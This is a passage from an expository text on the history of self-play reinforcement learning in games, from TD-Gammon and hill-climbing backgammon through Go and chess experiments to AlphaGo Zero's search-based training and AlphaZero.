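The dice in backgammon make the program explore by pushing games into positions that neither side would have chosen, so the network trains on a wide range of play. In a game without chance, two copies that always pick the move they rate highest may play nearly the same game repeatedly. They can then develop a terrible strategy that looks sound in the few positions they reach. Boyan worried that a program learning noughts and crosses might repeat one drawn game for ever, so he trained his network against a simple opponent that made some random moves.

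Backgammon games also end even when both players play badly. A player's checkers move only forwards unless the opponent hits them, and the dice break up repetitions. In some games without dice, two random networks could repeat the same positions indefinitely and never produce an outcome to learn from.

The values the network has to learn in backgammon are also fairly smooth. A small change in the arrangement of checkers usually changes the chance of winning only slightly, because the outcome still depends on the dice. In chess, a position is won, drawn or lost under perfect play, and moving one piece by one square can turn a win into a loss. Chess values are therefore presumably harder for a network to fit.

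Simple rules already work well in backgammon. Early in training, the network learned rules such as "exposed checkers are bad", which a weighted sum of the raw inputs can express. A player with only these rules beats a typical human beginner, so the network could then learn exceptions from much better games. For example, it learned that a certain space is valuable for blocking early in the game but is a liability once the player's other checkers have come home. Tesauro guessed that a weighted sum of the raw board would play chess or Go worse than a beginner, because a piece's value in those games depends so heavily on the pieces around it.

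His remaining explanation is that TD-Gammon could rank moves correctly even when its estimates of their value were inaccurate. Those estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, while good moves often differ from bad ones by much less. But the positions a player can reach in one move look very similar, so the network's errors on them tend to be about the same. If two moves are really worth 0.20 and 0.17 points and the network scores them at 0.31 and 0.28, it still picks the better move.

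Tesauro also warned about applying the method outside games, for instance to robot control or financial trading. A computer can fully simulate a board game, so a program can play as many games as time allows, and it knows exactly which position each move leads to. A trading program may have only a fixed amount of historical data, and a robot has to learn what its motor commands do. He recommended starting with tasks that a computer can mostly simulate, such as some robot navigation problems.

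### The same game without temporal-difference learning

If backgammon itself makes learning easy, a much cruder method ought to work as well. Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, tried one. Their network had 197 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3,980 weights, all of which started at zero. Instead of TD(λ) they used hill-climbing:

1. Add small random changes to the weights of the current champion to make a challenger.
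2. Play a few games between the two.
3. If the challenger wins enough of them, change the champion.

Pollack and Blair's program used no gradients and never predicted the result of a game. It improved quickly at first, then stalled because a lucky novice could replace a good champion. They called this the "Buster Douglas effect", after a boxer who held the heavyweight title for nine months. In response, they had the players play games in pairs, with the same dice and the sides reversed. They also moved the champion only 5% of the way towards a successful challenger, and required more wins later in training. After 100,000 rounds, the champion won 40% of its games against PUBEVAL, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. Their best players reached about 45%.

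The method was sensitive to its settings. When Pollack and Blair repeated the run ten times on the original schedule, only one run produced a competitive player. In the other nine, the number of wins required rose too early. After they tied each increase to the challengers' success rate, all ten runs produced competitive players, though none was quite as good as the original.

They also tested how much self-play contributed. In one set of runs, champion and challenger both played against a fixed opponent, a network saved from round 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 of the original run. Learning was quick against the weakest opponent until the learner started to win most games, and very slow against the strongest until it started to win some. A version that used the current champion as the opponent did better than all three. Boyan had found something similar with temporal-difference learning. His networks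 could not consistently beat a weak hand-written program even after training against it, while a network trained by self-play beat it in eight games out of ten. If a weak opponent keeps missing a winning move, the learner never discovers that its position was lost.

In *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, an earlier version of the study, Pollack and Blair called temporal-difference learning "non-essential" to TD-Gammon's success. In the 1998 paper, they accept that it gave some advantage but still credit mainly self-play and the dynamics of backgammon.

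### Mediocre stable states

Pollack and Blair also explained how self-play can go wrong. They described learning as a game between a teacher, who tries to expose weaknesses, and a student, who tries to avoid correction. In self-play, one program plays both roles. Hill-climbing changes the champion only when it loses, so any habit that prevents losses tends to survive, whether or not it is good play.

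One such habit is to aim for draws. Another is to steer every game into a narrow range of positions, where a challenger is unlikely to find a weakness. Even in a game without draws, the two sides could in effect collude, with no intention needed, by taking turns to lose. If each loses every second game through poor opening moves, neither ever wins a series, and training stops changing the champion. Pollack and Blair called such outcomes mediocre stable states. They are equilibria, in which neither side gains by changing its own behaviour alone. A program in one may appear to compete although its ability has stopped improving.

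Pollack and Blair argue that several properties of backgammon prevent this. Draws are impossible, and the dice keep games from settling into a narrow pattern. Early mistakes rarely give the opponent an easy win, which makes it hard to throw a game. To measure how uncertain the result stays during a game, they took positions from games that their final network played against itself and played each one out 200 times. As long as the two sides' checkers could still meet, a player's chance of winning typically stayed between about 15% and 85%, so almost every move could still affect the result and give the program something to learn from. Chance also plays a large part in Monopoly, but an early lead in property tends to grow, so randomness alone may not be enough.

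This part of their argument remained a conjecture, because they did not run the same hill-climber on a game without these properties to compare how often it got stuck.

### Tesauro's reply

Pollack and Blair had believed that their players were about as good as Tesauro's early networks, but nobody had tested those networks against PUBEVAL. Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, did so, with 10,000 games for each:

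| Training method | Hidden units | Wins against PUBEVAL |
|---|---|---|
| TD(λ), networks from 1992 | 10 | 50.7% |
| TD(λ), networks from 1992 | 20 | 55.7% |
| TD(λ), networks from 1992 | 40 | 60.2% |
| Hill-climbing, Pollack and Blair | 20 | About 40%, once 45% |
| Hill-climbing, Tesauro's replication | 20 | 41% at best |

For networks of equal size, the gap is 11 to 16 percentage points. Tesauro equated one percentage point with about 35 points on the rating scale used for human players, so the gap is roughly 400 to 550 rating points, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one.

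Tesauro suspected that hill-climbing had learned only a weighted sum of the inputs. PUBEVAL consists of two weighted sums, one for general play and one for the final race, so a network with hidden units ought to be able to beat it. In his replication, progress stopped while the weights were still very small. The squashing function is almost a straight line near zero, so a network with small weights behaves as if it had no hidden units. Tesauro called this a working hypothesis, and it fits the evidence well. In a game as forgiving as backgammon, self-play was enough for even a very crude learner to find the simple rules, but finding the exceptions apparently required temporal-difference learning.

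### Go without dice

Checkers, chess and Go have rules as definite as backgammon's and results as easy to check. If those conditions were sufficient, TD-Gammon's method should have worked for them too. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and try to surround more territory than the opponent. A group of stones comes off the board when no empty intersection remains next to it.

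Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski (2001), in *Learning to Evaluate Go Positions via Temporal Difference Methods*, describe work begun in the early 1990s on a 9 by 9 board. They first copied Tesauro's approach closely, with 82 inputs, 40 hidden units and one output that predicted the margin of victory. To replace the randomness of the dice, they chose each move with probability proportional to e^(βV), where V is the network's score for the resulting position. When β is zero, all moves are equally likely, and as β rises, the program chooses the highest-scoring move more often. The network needed 659,000 games to slightly outperform Wally, a weak free program. That is more than three times the training of Tesauro's 40-unit network, and it produced a much weaker player on a reduced board.

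They then redesigned the network around the structure of Go. It applied the same small pattern detectors across the whole board, so it did not have to learn each pattern separately at each location. They also built in the fact that swapping the colours of all the stones reverses the evaluation. The network predicted which player would end up with each point of the board, which gave it 81 results to learn from in each game instead of one. It had fewer than 500 weights, compared with more than 3,000 in the first network.

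The new network narrowly beat Wally after 3,000 games of self-play, while the first had needed about 220 times as many. Both networks' self-play included random moves, so a lack of exploration cannot have been the first network's main problem. The first network lacked a suitable design and a more informative outcome signal.

Even so, training against another program worked better than self-play. A network that practised against Wally, weakened with random moves to keep the match even, improved at about the same pace at first and then pulled ahead. After about 2,000 games, both networks began to fit their own opponents too closely and got worse against Many Faces of Go, a commercial program. When the researchers switched the Wally-trained network to practising against Many Faces, it could reliably beat that program after 1,000 more games, with the program set to level 2 or 3 out of 20, which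 largely disabled its look-ahead. The achievement was modest, because Go programs of the time played barely above the level of a human beginner.

Schraudolph and colleagues concluded that self-play is slow because the network starts out ignorant and has to improve without ever seeing skilled play. Boyan found the opposite in backgammon, where self-play worked far better than training against a fixed program. The results may differ because the Go researchers adjusted their opponents to the learner's strength and Boyan did not. Another possible reason is that a network learns less from random play in Go than in backgammon.

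A single evaluation function for the whole of Go remained hard to learn. Almost twenty years after the first of these experiments, *Temporal difference search* (2012) described a program that retrained its evaluation function during the game, rather than learning to score every possible position in advance. The retraining took seconds and used games the program played against itself from the current position.

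### Two chess programs

Chess poses a different difficulty. When a knight attacks the king and queen at once, the king has to move and the queen is lost. A network that learns only from results has to see many such forks before it learns that the queen's position matters and the number of weak pawns does not. Thrun uses this example in *Learning To Play the Game of Chess* to explain why he gave his program, NeuroChess, a good deal of help.

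Thrun's NeuroChess described each position by 175 features, provided by the programmer Hans Berliner, rather than by the raw board, because a small change in the board can mean a huge change in value. This agrees with Tesauro's point about smoothness. Before NeuroChess learned to evaluate positions, Thrun trained a separate network on 120,000 expert games to predict the features two plies later. That network indicated which features of the present position would affect the later one, and the evaluation network used this as an extra guide. Each training game opened with a random number of moves from a grandmaster game, and the program finished it by self-play.

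Thrun ran into a problem that Samuel had admitted in a footnote. In chess, a function that rates every position as zero is consistent with itself except at the end of a game. To stop NeuroChess from drifting towards such a function, Thrun made the learning rate 20 times higher for final positions.

With both programs searching two plies, NeuroChess won 316 of 2,400 games (about 13%) against GNU-Chess, a free program that researchers often used as a benchmark. Without guidance from the prediction network, it won 239. When GNU-Chess searched four plies and NeuroChess still searched two, NeuroChess won 11. It had learned to protect its pieces and its king, but it played openings very badly.

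NeuroChess learned one of its errors directly from the expert games. In the first few moves, it often brought its queen to the centre, where the opponent could attack it. Grandmasters usually put a queen there only when it is safe, so in their games a central queen is associated with winning, and the program learned this as a general rule. Thrun found that more self-play removed the habit but drastically increased training time, because every move of self-play required a search.

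Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver (2000), in *Learning to Play Chess Using Temporal Differences*, instead kept KnightCap's evaluation function simple. They argued that TD-Gammon had an advantage Tesauro had not listed. It could compete with people while looking only one move ahead, possibly because people cannot search far in backgammon either. A chess program has to look far ahead to avoid missing tactics, so it needs an evaluation function fast enough to apply to a vast number of positions. Large neural networks were too slow for this, and Thrun's network took about a hundred times as long as a well-optimised weighted sum.

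KnightCap's evaluation function was a weighted sum, and the program learned the weights with TDLeaf(λ), a variant of TD(λ). The score that minimax gives a position is the score of the position at the end of the best line of play the search has found. TDLeaf(λ) compares the scores of these end positions from one move to the next and adjusts the weights to correct the evaluation function in the positions where the program used it.

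Baxter and colleagues set the pieces to standard values (1 for a pawn, 4 for a knight or bishop, 6 for a rook and 12 for a queen) and every other weight to zero. They then let the program play people and other programs on an Internet chess server. In three days and 308 games, its rating rose from 1650, an average club player's level, to 2150, a human master's. With a 500-point gap, the stronger player's expected score is about 95%. Its rating then levelled off, chiefly because the program kept repeating weak openings. After the researchers added a way to learn openings, it reached 2400 to 2500 on another server, but faster programs that searched more deeply still beat it easily.

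The researchers chose Internet play because self-play tends to settle too early on one way of playing, and they named this choice as the main reason for their success. A changing set of opponents supplies some of the variety that dice supply in backgammon. But opponents also blunder, so KnightCap ignored most improvements in its position unless it had predicted the opponent's move. Otherwise it would have learned to expect blunders. Samuel had made a similar correction for Beta's blunders. KnightCap also rose quickly partly because it started with sensible piece values, which let it skip the long early stage in which a program plays at random.

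Self-play had some success in chess. Baxter and colleagues report that Beal and Smith used essentially the same algorithm in 1997 with self-play and some random moves. In about 2,000 games, their program learned piece values at least as good as the traditional 1, 3, 3, 5 and 9. But its evaluation function counted only material, so it had only a few values to learn.

### Back to checkers

Among top-level programs, TD-Gammon remained an isolated success for about a decade. Schaeffer, Hlynka and Jussila (2001), in *Temporal Difference Learning Applied to a High-Performance Game-Playing Program*, wrote that nobody else had shown temporal-difference learning to be effective in a world-class program. Many developers doubted that learned weights could match the best hand-tuned ones. Schaeffer and his colleagues tested this on Chinook, the champion checkers program, and found that the learned weights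 could compete with weights people had spent five years tuning.

The good results in checkers show that temporal-difference learning can work in a game that has no dice and is full of tactics. But Chinook was already a world-class program before the experiment began. Learning took over only the job of adjusting its weights, which was narrower than what Tesauro's first network did, starting from random play and finding its own features.

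## AlphaGo Zero: search as the teacher

DeepMind's AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap, began by copying people. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained a neural network on about 30 million positions from an online Go server, until it could predict the human player's next move 57% of the time. They then improved the network by self-play. It played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and they adjusted its weights to make the winners' moves more likely and the losers' moves less likely. After a day of this, it won more than 80% of its games against the network that had only copied people.

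The improved policy then played 30 million games against itself, and the researchers used one position from each game to train a separate value network to predict the winner from a given position. When they trained the value network on whole human games instead, it memorised the results, because consecutive positions differ by a single stone and share the same winner.

AlphaGo combined its networks with Monte Carlo tree search, a form of look-ahead that mostly explores the moves that have looked best so far. To judge a position, it averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout, in which a much cruder policy quickly plays the game to the end. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. As DeepMind recounts, AlphaGo then beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

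Self-play had a limited role in AlphaGo. The search worked better with a policy trained only to imitate human moves than with the self-play policy, even though the self-play policy was the stronger player on its own. Silver and colleagues suggested that this was because people choose from a varied set of promising moves, while self-play had concentrated the policy on a single best move. AlphaGo therefore used human games to learn which moves to consider and self-play to learn how to judge positions. The search did not improve the policy, because the network chose its moves in training without looking ahead.

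### What AlphaGo Zero removed

AlphaGo Zero, which Silver and colleagues described in October 2017, used no human games. Its network started with random weights, so it played at random at first. The researchers also dropped the rollouts, merged the two networks into one, and removed the hand-made inputs, which had included a calculation of whether certain captures would work. AlphaGo Zero also did without earlier programs' rule against filling in the empty points that keep one's own stones alive.

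AlphaGo Zero's main addition was search during training. It searched before every move of its self-play games, and its network learned to predict the moves the search would choose instead of the moves of human experts.

The network's input is the arrangement of stones in the current position and the seven before it, plus whose turn it is. It needs some history because Go forbids certain repetitions. It outputs a policy p, which gives a probability to each of the 361 points on the board and to passing, and a value v between −1 and 1, which predicts the result for the player to move.

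### How the search picks a move

The search builds a tree of positions, starting from the one on the board. For every move in the tree it keeps a visit count N, an average value Q, and the prior P, which is the probability that the network gave the move. One simulation has three steps:

1. From the current position, follow the move with the highest Q + U, and repeat until the path reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated.
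2. Run the network on that position to get its value and the priors of the moves that follow.
3. Go back along the path, add 1 to each move's visit count, and update each Q to the average of all the values found beyond that move, counted from the side of the player who made it.

U is a bonus for moves that the network favours or that the search has rarely tried:

U(s, a) = k · P(s, a) · √(total visits to all moves from s) / (1 + N(s, a))

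Here, s is a position, a is a move, and k is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Each visit to a move increases the denominator and shrinks its bonus. The search follows the network's priors at first and relies more on Q as visits accumulate.

Suppose that only three moves are possible, that the network gives them priors of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and that k is 1. After 1,600 simulations, the search might have these (invented) results:

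| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Average value Q | Bonus U | Q + U | Share of visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 800 | 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.210 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 600 | 0.177 | 0.033 | 0.210 | 0.375 |
| C | 0.3 | 200 | 0.150 | 0.060 | 0.210 | 0.125 |

The network gave A the lowest prior probability, but A's average value was slightly higher than B's, which was enough to give it half of the visits. If every evaluation had equalled the averages in the table and the search had started with B, it would not have tried A until the seventh simulation. The three sums in the table are equal because the search always picks the move with the highest sum, and each visit then lowers that sum. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) describes how the sums for different moves also tend to approach one another over time in real searches.

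The program chooses each move with probability proportional to N^(1/τ), where N is the move's visit count. The temperature τ is 1 for the first 30 moves of a self-play game, so in the example the program would play A half the time. After that, τ is close to zero, and the program always plays the most visited move. AlphaGo had also chosen moves by visit count, because a few outlying evaluations can distort a move's average value more easily than its visit count.

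### What the network learns from each game

For every position in a game, the program stores the visit shares, which form a list called π. When the game ends, it adds the result z, which is +1 if the player to move in that position went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce this loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

- (z − v)² is the value error, the squared difference between the actual result and the network's prediction.
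- −πᵀ log p is the policy error. It multiplies the logarithm of each move's probability by that move's share of visits, adds the products and reverses the sign. It is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the visit shares.
- c‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the weights, multiplied by c = 0.0001. It penalises large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise its training games.

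In the example, the policy target is 0.5 for A, 0.375 for B and 0.125 for C. If the network predicted a value of 0.2 and the player to move won, the value error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The policy error is −(0.5 ln 0.2 + 0.375 ln 0.5 + 0.125 ln 0.3), or about 1.215. The lowest possible policy error for this target is about 0.974, which a network would have if its probabilities matched the target. A small training step therefore makes A more probable and B and C less probable, and raises the predicted value.

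A win or loss gives little information about individual moves, and the policy target makes up for this. The search recommends a move for every position, so a 200-move game produces 200 recommendations as well as one winner. Schraudolph and colleagues had also added information to the outcome signal in Go, but AlphaGo Zero gets its additional information from its own search.

The value target is the game's final result, which corresponds to setting λ to 1 in TD-Gammon's learning rule. Because AlphaGo Zero learns its values from real results, it needs no fixed term like Samuel's piece advantage to anchor them.

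### Why the search plays better than the network

The search gets all its estimates from the network, but it can play better than the network alone because it also uses the rules to work out exactly which position follows from each move. The network can often judge a later position more easily because the threats have already played out. In Shannon's queen exchange, for example, the search would find the recapture and lower its average estimate for the capture. Averaging over hundreds of positions also cancels some of the network's errors, but not those it makes in all of them.

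Training then adjusts the network to match the result of the search, so it can suggest the better move without searching. The next search uses the updated network. Samuel's rote learner also built each search on earlier ones, but it could reuse a score only for the exact position it had stored. A neural network can apply what it has learned to new positions.

Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, found a more precise account of what the visit counts represent. They showed that the visit shares approximate the policy y that maximises

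qᵀy − λ · KL(p, y)

where q lists the average values of the moves, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far y is from the network's policy p. (This λ has nothing to do with the one in TD-Gammon.) The formula rewards moves that the search found to be good and penalises straying from the network's policy. The penalty's weight, λ, shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of simulations, so a longer search relies more on its own results.

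If the values in q are right, the best y is at least as good as p. Setting y equal to p makes the penalty zero and gives a score of qᵀp, so the maximum score is at least qᵀp. Since the penalty is never negative, qᵀy for the best y is also at least qᵀp. In the example, choosing moves by the network's priors gives an average value of 0.2 × 0.200 + 0.5 × 0.177 + 0.3 × 0.150, or about 0.174. Choosing them by visit shares gives about 0.185.

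This argument does not guarantee improvement in the real program, because q contains errors and visit counts only approximate the ideal policy. The approximation is poor when simulations are few, since a good move that the search discovers late may collect few visits before the search ends, and a move it never tries collects none. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) uses a later variant, Gumbel AlphaZero, which changes how the search divides its simulations and builds the training target so that improvement is guaranteed even with a small budget. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such guarantees are unusual, and researchers often use tree search mainly as a rule of thumb.

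The evidence that search helps AlphaGo Zero is therefore mostly experimental, but it is strong. With five seconds per move, the fully trained program had an Elo rating of 5,185. Its network alone, always playing the most probable move, was rated 3,055. Taken literally, the 2,130-point gap means that the network would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program.

The method also needs the search to keep choosing better moves than the network alone as the network improves. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced a successor called MuZero, tested this on the video game Ms. Pac-Man and found that search consistently improved play throughout training. Longer searches increased playing strength much more in Go than in Ms. Pac-Man. As the network improves, it gives the search better suggestions and evaluations, so the target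 that the network learns to match also changes. The two would agree everywhere if the network played perfectly, but they could also agree on a mistake that the search never corrects.

### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber independently developed nearly the same method, which they called expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). They published a version without a value network after DeepMind had submitted the AlphaGo Zero paper but before it came out. In their terms, the search is an expert and the network is an apprentice. The apprentice learns to imitate the expert, and the improved apprentice then guides the search, which makes the expert stronger. They compared this to a person who studies positions slowly, develops better intuitions, and uses them to study more effectively.

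They tested the method on Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of stones. On a 9 by 9 board, they trained one network to imitate only the move that the search chose, and another to match the share of visits that the search gave each move. The two networks predicted the chosen move with almost the same accuracy, but the one trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo points stronger, probably because visit shares distinguish harmless mistakes from serious ones. If the search divided its visits almost evenly between two moves, training penalizes the network only slightly for preferring the wrong one.

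The apprentice network also made the search much stronger. The guided search won 97% of its games against the same search without guidance. Doubling the unguided search's simulations gave it a score of only 56% against the original. As training continued, later apprentices playing without search comfortably beat earlier experts that used it.

The final program won 75% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program with a hand-made theorem prover, when both used 10,000 simulations per move, and 59% when MoHex used 100,000. A newer version of MoHex was about 250 Elo points stronger than 1.0 on a larger board, so Anthony and colleagues did not claim to have the best Hex program. But AlphaGo Zero used about 100,000 times as much computation in training, so their results are good evidence that the method works even without DeepMind's resources.

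Anthony and colleagues also compared expert iteration with policy-gradient learning, which AlphaGo had used in its self-play stage. Starting from the same network, expert iteration learned faster, reached a stronger policy and showed no sign of instability. They attributed this stability to the search. A learner that only adjusts towards winning moves may exploit a weakness in its current opponent and get worse in other ways. A search considers several replies to each move, so it can find the opponent's best defence before the network learns to rely on the opponent playing a weaker one.

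### Three days and forty days

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice, each time from random weights. In the first run, which lasted about three days, the program played 4.9 million games against itself. It ran 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol after several months of training. After 72 hours, DeepMind matched the two programs under the conditions of the match in Seoul, with two hours of thinking time each, and AlphaGo Zero won 100–0. It ran on one machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

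The second run used a network about twice as deep and lasted about 40 days and 29 million games. Silver and colleagues then held a tournament with five seconds per move:

| Player | Source of training data | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | Self-play | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games, then self-play | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Human games, then self-play | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | Human games, then self-play | 3,144 |
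| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | Self-play | 3,055 |

The researchers included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol when calculating the ratings, because ratings based only on games between versions of AlphaGo are unrealistically high. Even without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which used search and ran on 176 graphics processors.

AlphaGo Master beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. It used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and kept the hand-made inputs and rollouts. AlphaGo Zero won a 100-game match against it 89–11, with two hours per player, close to the 87% that their ratings predict. The match shows that a program can reach the highest level without human games. It is weaker evidence that human games did harm, because the two programs also differed in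 other ways.

The change of training data only partly explains the 100–0 result. Silver and Hassabis attribute the program's greater power and efficiency mainly to the new algorithm, but the network's design also mattered a great deal. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained four network designs on the same self-play games and combined each with AlphaGo Zero's search. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's type of network with a residual network, in which shortcuts carry information past some of the layers, added more than 600 Elo points. Merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. Together, these gains are almost as large as the 1,446-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and the final AlphaGo Zero.

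### The network that learned from people

To test self-play more directly, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on human games. It learned from amateur games on the same server that AlphaGo had used, and they tested its predictions on games between professionals:

| Training | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Human games, 3 days | 54.3% | 0.207 |
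| Self-play, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, 40 days, larger network | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The human-trained network was better at predicting what a professional would play, but it was worse at playing Go. With search, it was the stronger player early in the first run, and the self-taught program overtook it within 24 hours. Silver and colleagues concluded that AlphaGo Zero might be learning a strategy unlike human play. (They also wrote that the human-trained network was better at predicting the winners of professional games, but the errors in their own table show the opposite.)

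A network that imitates people learns their mistakes along with their good moves, which probably helps explain why the human-trained network played worse than the self-play one. But their training differed in other ways too. The set of human games was fixed, while the self-play games grew in number and improved as training went on. Each human example also contained only the move played, instead of visit shares for all the moves. Finally, the researchers gave the value error a weight of only 0.01 when they trained on human games, to stop the network from memorising the results. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the difference came from the quality of human play.

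### The 55% rule and the exploration noise

After every 1,000 training steps, AlphaGo Zero tested its current network in 400 games against the best one so far, both using search. If the current network won more than 55%, it became the new best player and generated the next 25,000 self-play games. An equally strong network would pass this test by luck only about 2% of the time. Samuel's program used a similar rule to decide when Beta should copy Alpha's formula. Anthony and colleagues found no need for such a test in Hex, where it would also have taken too much computation, so the test was probably a safeguard rather than the reason the method works.

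The network trained on positions drawn at random from the latest 500,000 games, so each new batch of games replaced only a twentieth of the data. Silver and colleagues reported that learning was smooth, without the oscillations or sudden forgetting that earlier research had led them to expect. AlphaGo had practised against a pool of its older versions to avoid such problems, whereas AlphaGo Zero played only against its current best version.

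Go has no dice to vary the games, so the researchers added randomness in two ways. One was to choose the first 30 moves of each game in proportion to their visits. The other was to change the priors at the start of each search:

P = 0.75 p + 0.25 η

Here η is a list of random numbers that add up to 1. The researchers drew it from a Dirichlet distribution set to give most of the total to a few moves and almost nothing to the rest. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.0001 and the noise gives it 0.2. The move's prior rises to about 0.05, which is enough for the search to try it. If the move is bad, its average value stays low and the search mostly ignores it, but if it is good, the search visits it more often and the network learns to suggest it.

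Without this noise, the search might never try a good move if the network gave it a probability near zero. In Hex, Anthony and colleagues used a different formula, which made the search try every available move at least once.

The program also resigned clearly lost games to save computation. To check that it wasn't resigning too early, the researchers had it play a tenth of the games to the end, and set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations would be in games it could have won.

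### Ladders came late

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do. By 19 hours, its games showed that it had learned the basics of territory and of keeping groups alive. It rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play and favoured some of them for a time, but later preferred previously unknown variations.

AlphaGo Zero was surprisingly slow to learn ladders, which people learn in their first lessons. In a ladder, one player threatens to capture a group with every move, and the other can avoid capture only by adding one stone at a time, so the group extends diagonally across the board. It is captured at the edge unless it reaches a friendly stone on the way. A ladder can therefore last dozens of moves, and a single distant stone can decide the outcome.

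To read a ladder, a person needs only to see the pattern and follow the diagonal, but the search has to work through the moves and may not reach the end unless the network already favours the right move at each step. That may be why AlphaGo Zero learned ladders late, although Silver and colleagues did not test this explanation. AlphaGo had not needed to learn ladders from games in the same way, because its programmers had given it inputs that showed whether a ladder would work.

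### What people still supplied

AlphaGo Zero learned without human examples, but Silver and colleagues listed several kinds of knowledge about Go that they had built in. The program had perfect knowledge of the rules, which it used to find legal moves, work out the positions in its search and score finished games. Its network took the board as a 19 by 19 grid, which suited a design that people had developed for recognising images. Because rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the game, the researchers could also use each position as eight training examples.

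The AlphaGo Zero team chose the training settings with the same image-recognition research in mind and tuned the search automatically, using a network from a preliminary run. Before the 40-day run, they tuned the search again with the network from the three-day run. Each run started from random weights, but the search settings depended on networks trained in earlier runs.

Human players usually end a game of Go when both can see who owns which area, and the usual scoring rules are not well defined if play stops before the boundaries are settled. A program that plays at random early in training will often stop before then. The researchers therefore trained it with the Tromp–Taylor rules, a version of Go's scoring that a computer can apply to any final board, and ended every game after at most 722 moves. They used ordinary Chinese rules for matches against other programs. Training the program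 on a different game would require replacing these rules and the other built-in knowledge of Go, which DeepMind soon did for chess and shogi.

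## AlphaZero: one algorithm for chess, shogi and Go

About two months after the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver, Hubert and colleagues introduced AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi as well as Go. The team published a fuller account a year later in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018). Chess was a demanding test because the best chess programs, usually called engines, had been tuned by hand for decades, and self-taught programs were much weaker. Giraffe, for example, learned by self-play from hand-made inputs and reached roughly the level of an international master, the rank below grandmaster.

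### What changed from AlphaGo Zero

AlphaZero kept AlphaGo Zero's loss function and most of its search, but it had to allow for draws, which are common in chess. AlphaGo Zero estimated the probability of winning, whereas AlphaZero estimates the expected outcome, counting a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Suppose one move leads to a win 30% of the time, a draw 60% and a loss 10%, while another leads to a win 35%, a draw 35% and a loss 30%. AlphaZero would choose the first move because its expected outcome is 0.20, compared with 0.05 for the second, even though a program that maximized only its chance of winning would choose the second.

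AlphaGo Zero had used the symmetry of the Go board in training and to even out the network's errors during search. This doesn't work in chess, where pawns move only forwards and castling differs on the two sides of the board. AlphaZero did not use symmetry, even for Go.

Silver and colleagues also dropped the 55% test for new networks. AlphaZero has a single network that changes continually, and the latest version always plays the training games. They report that independent training runs all reached a similar strength, so the test was not essential.

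AlphaZero used the same settings for all three games, except for the learning-rate schedule and the exploration noise, which the researchers scaled to the typical number of legal moves in each game. They also used the same type of convolutional network, although it seemed better suited to Go. It applies the same small pattern detectors all over the board, but a chess queen can cross the board in one move, and a pawn's options depend on its row.

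AlphaZero used the same algorithm for all three games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each, starting from random weights, so the chess network could not play shogi. People also had to supply each game's rules and a way to encode its positions and moves. The chess encoding has 8 × 8 × 73 = 4,672 possible moves, one for each combination of a starting square and one of 73 ways of moving from it.

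### Training and results

DeepMind used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to play the training games and 16 second-generation TPUs to train the networks. In the final matches, AlphaZero played Stockfish, an open-source engine that had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC); Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion; and AlphaGo Zero.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | About 9 hours | About 12 hours | About 13 days |
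| Time taken to overtake an established program | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 2 hours (Elmo) | 30 hours (AlphaGo Lee) |
| Final match | 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses against Stockfish | 91.2% wins against Elmo | 61% wins against AlphaGo Zero |

The training times are short only because so many chips worked in parallel. A single TPU would have needed about five years to do what 5,000 did in nine hours. According to the preprint, AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in those nine hours, or more than 1,300 a second.

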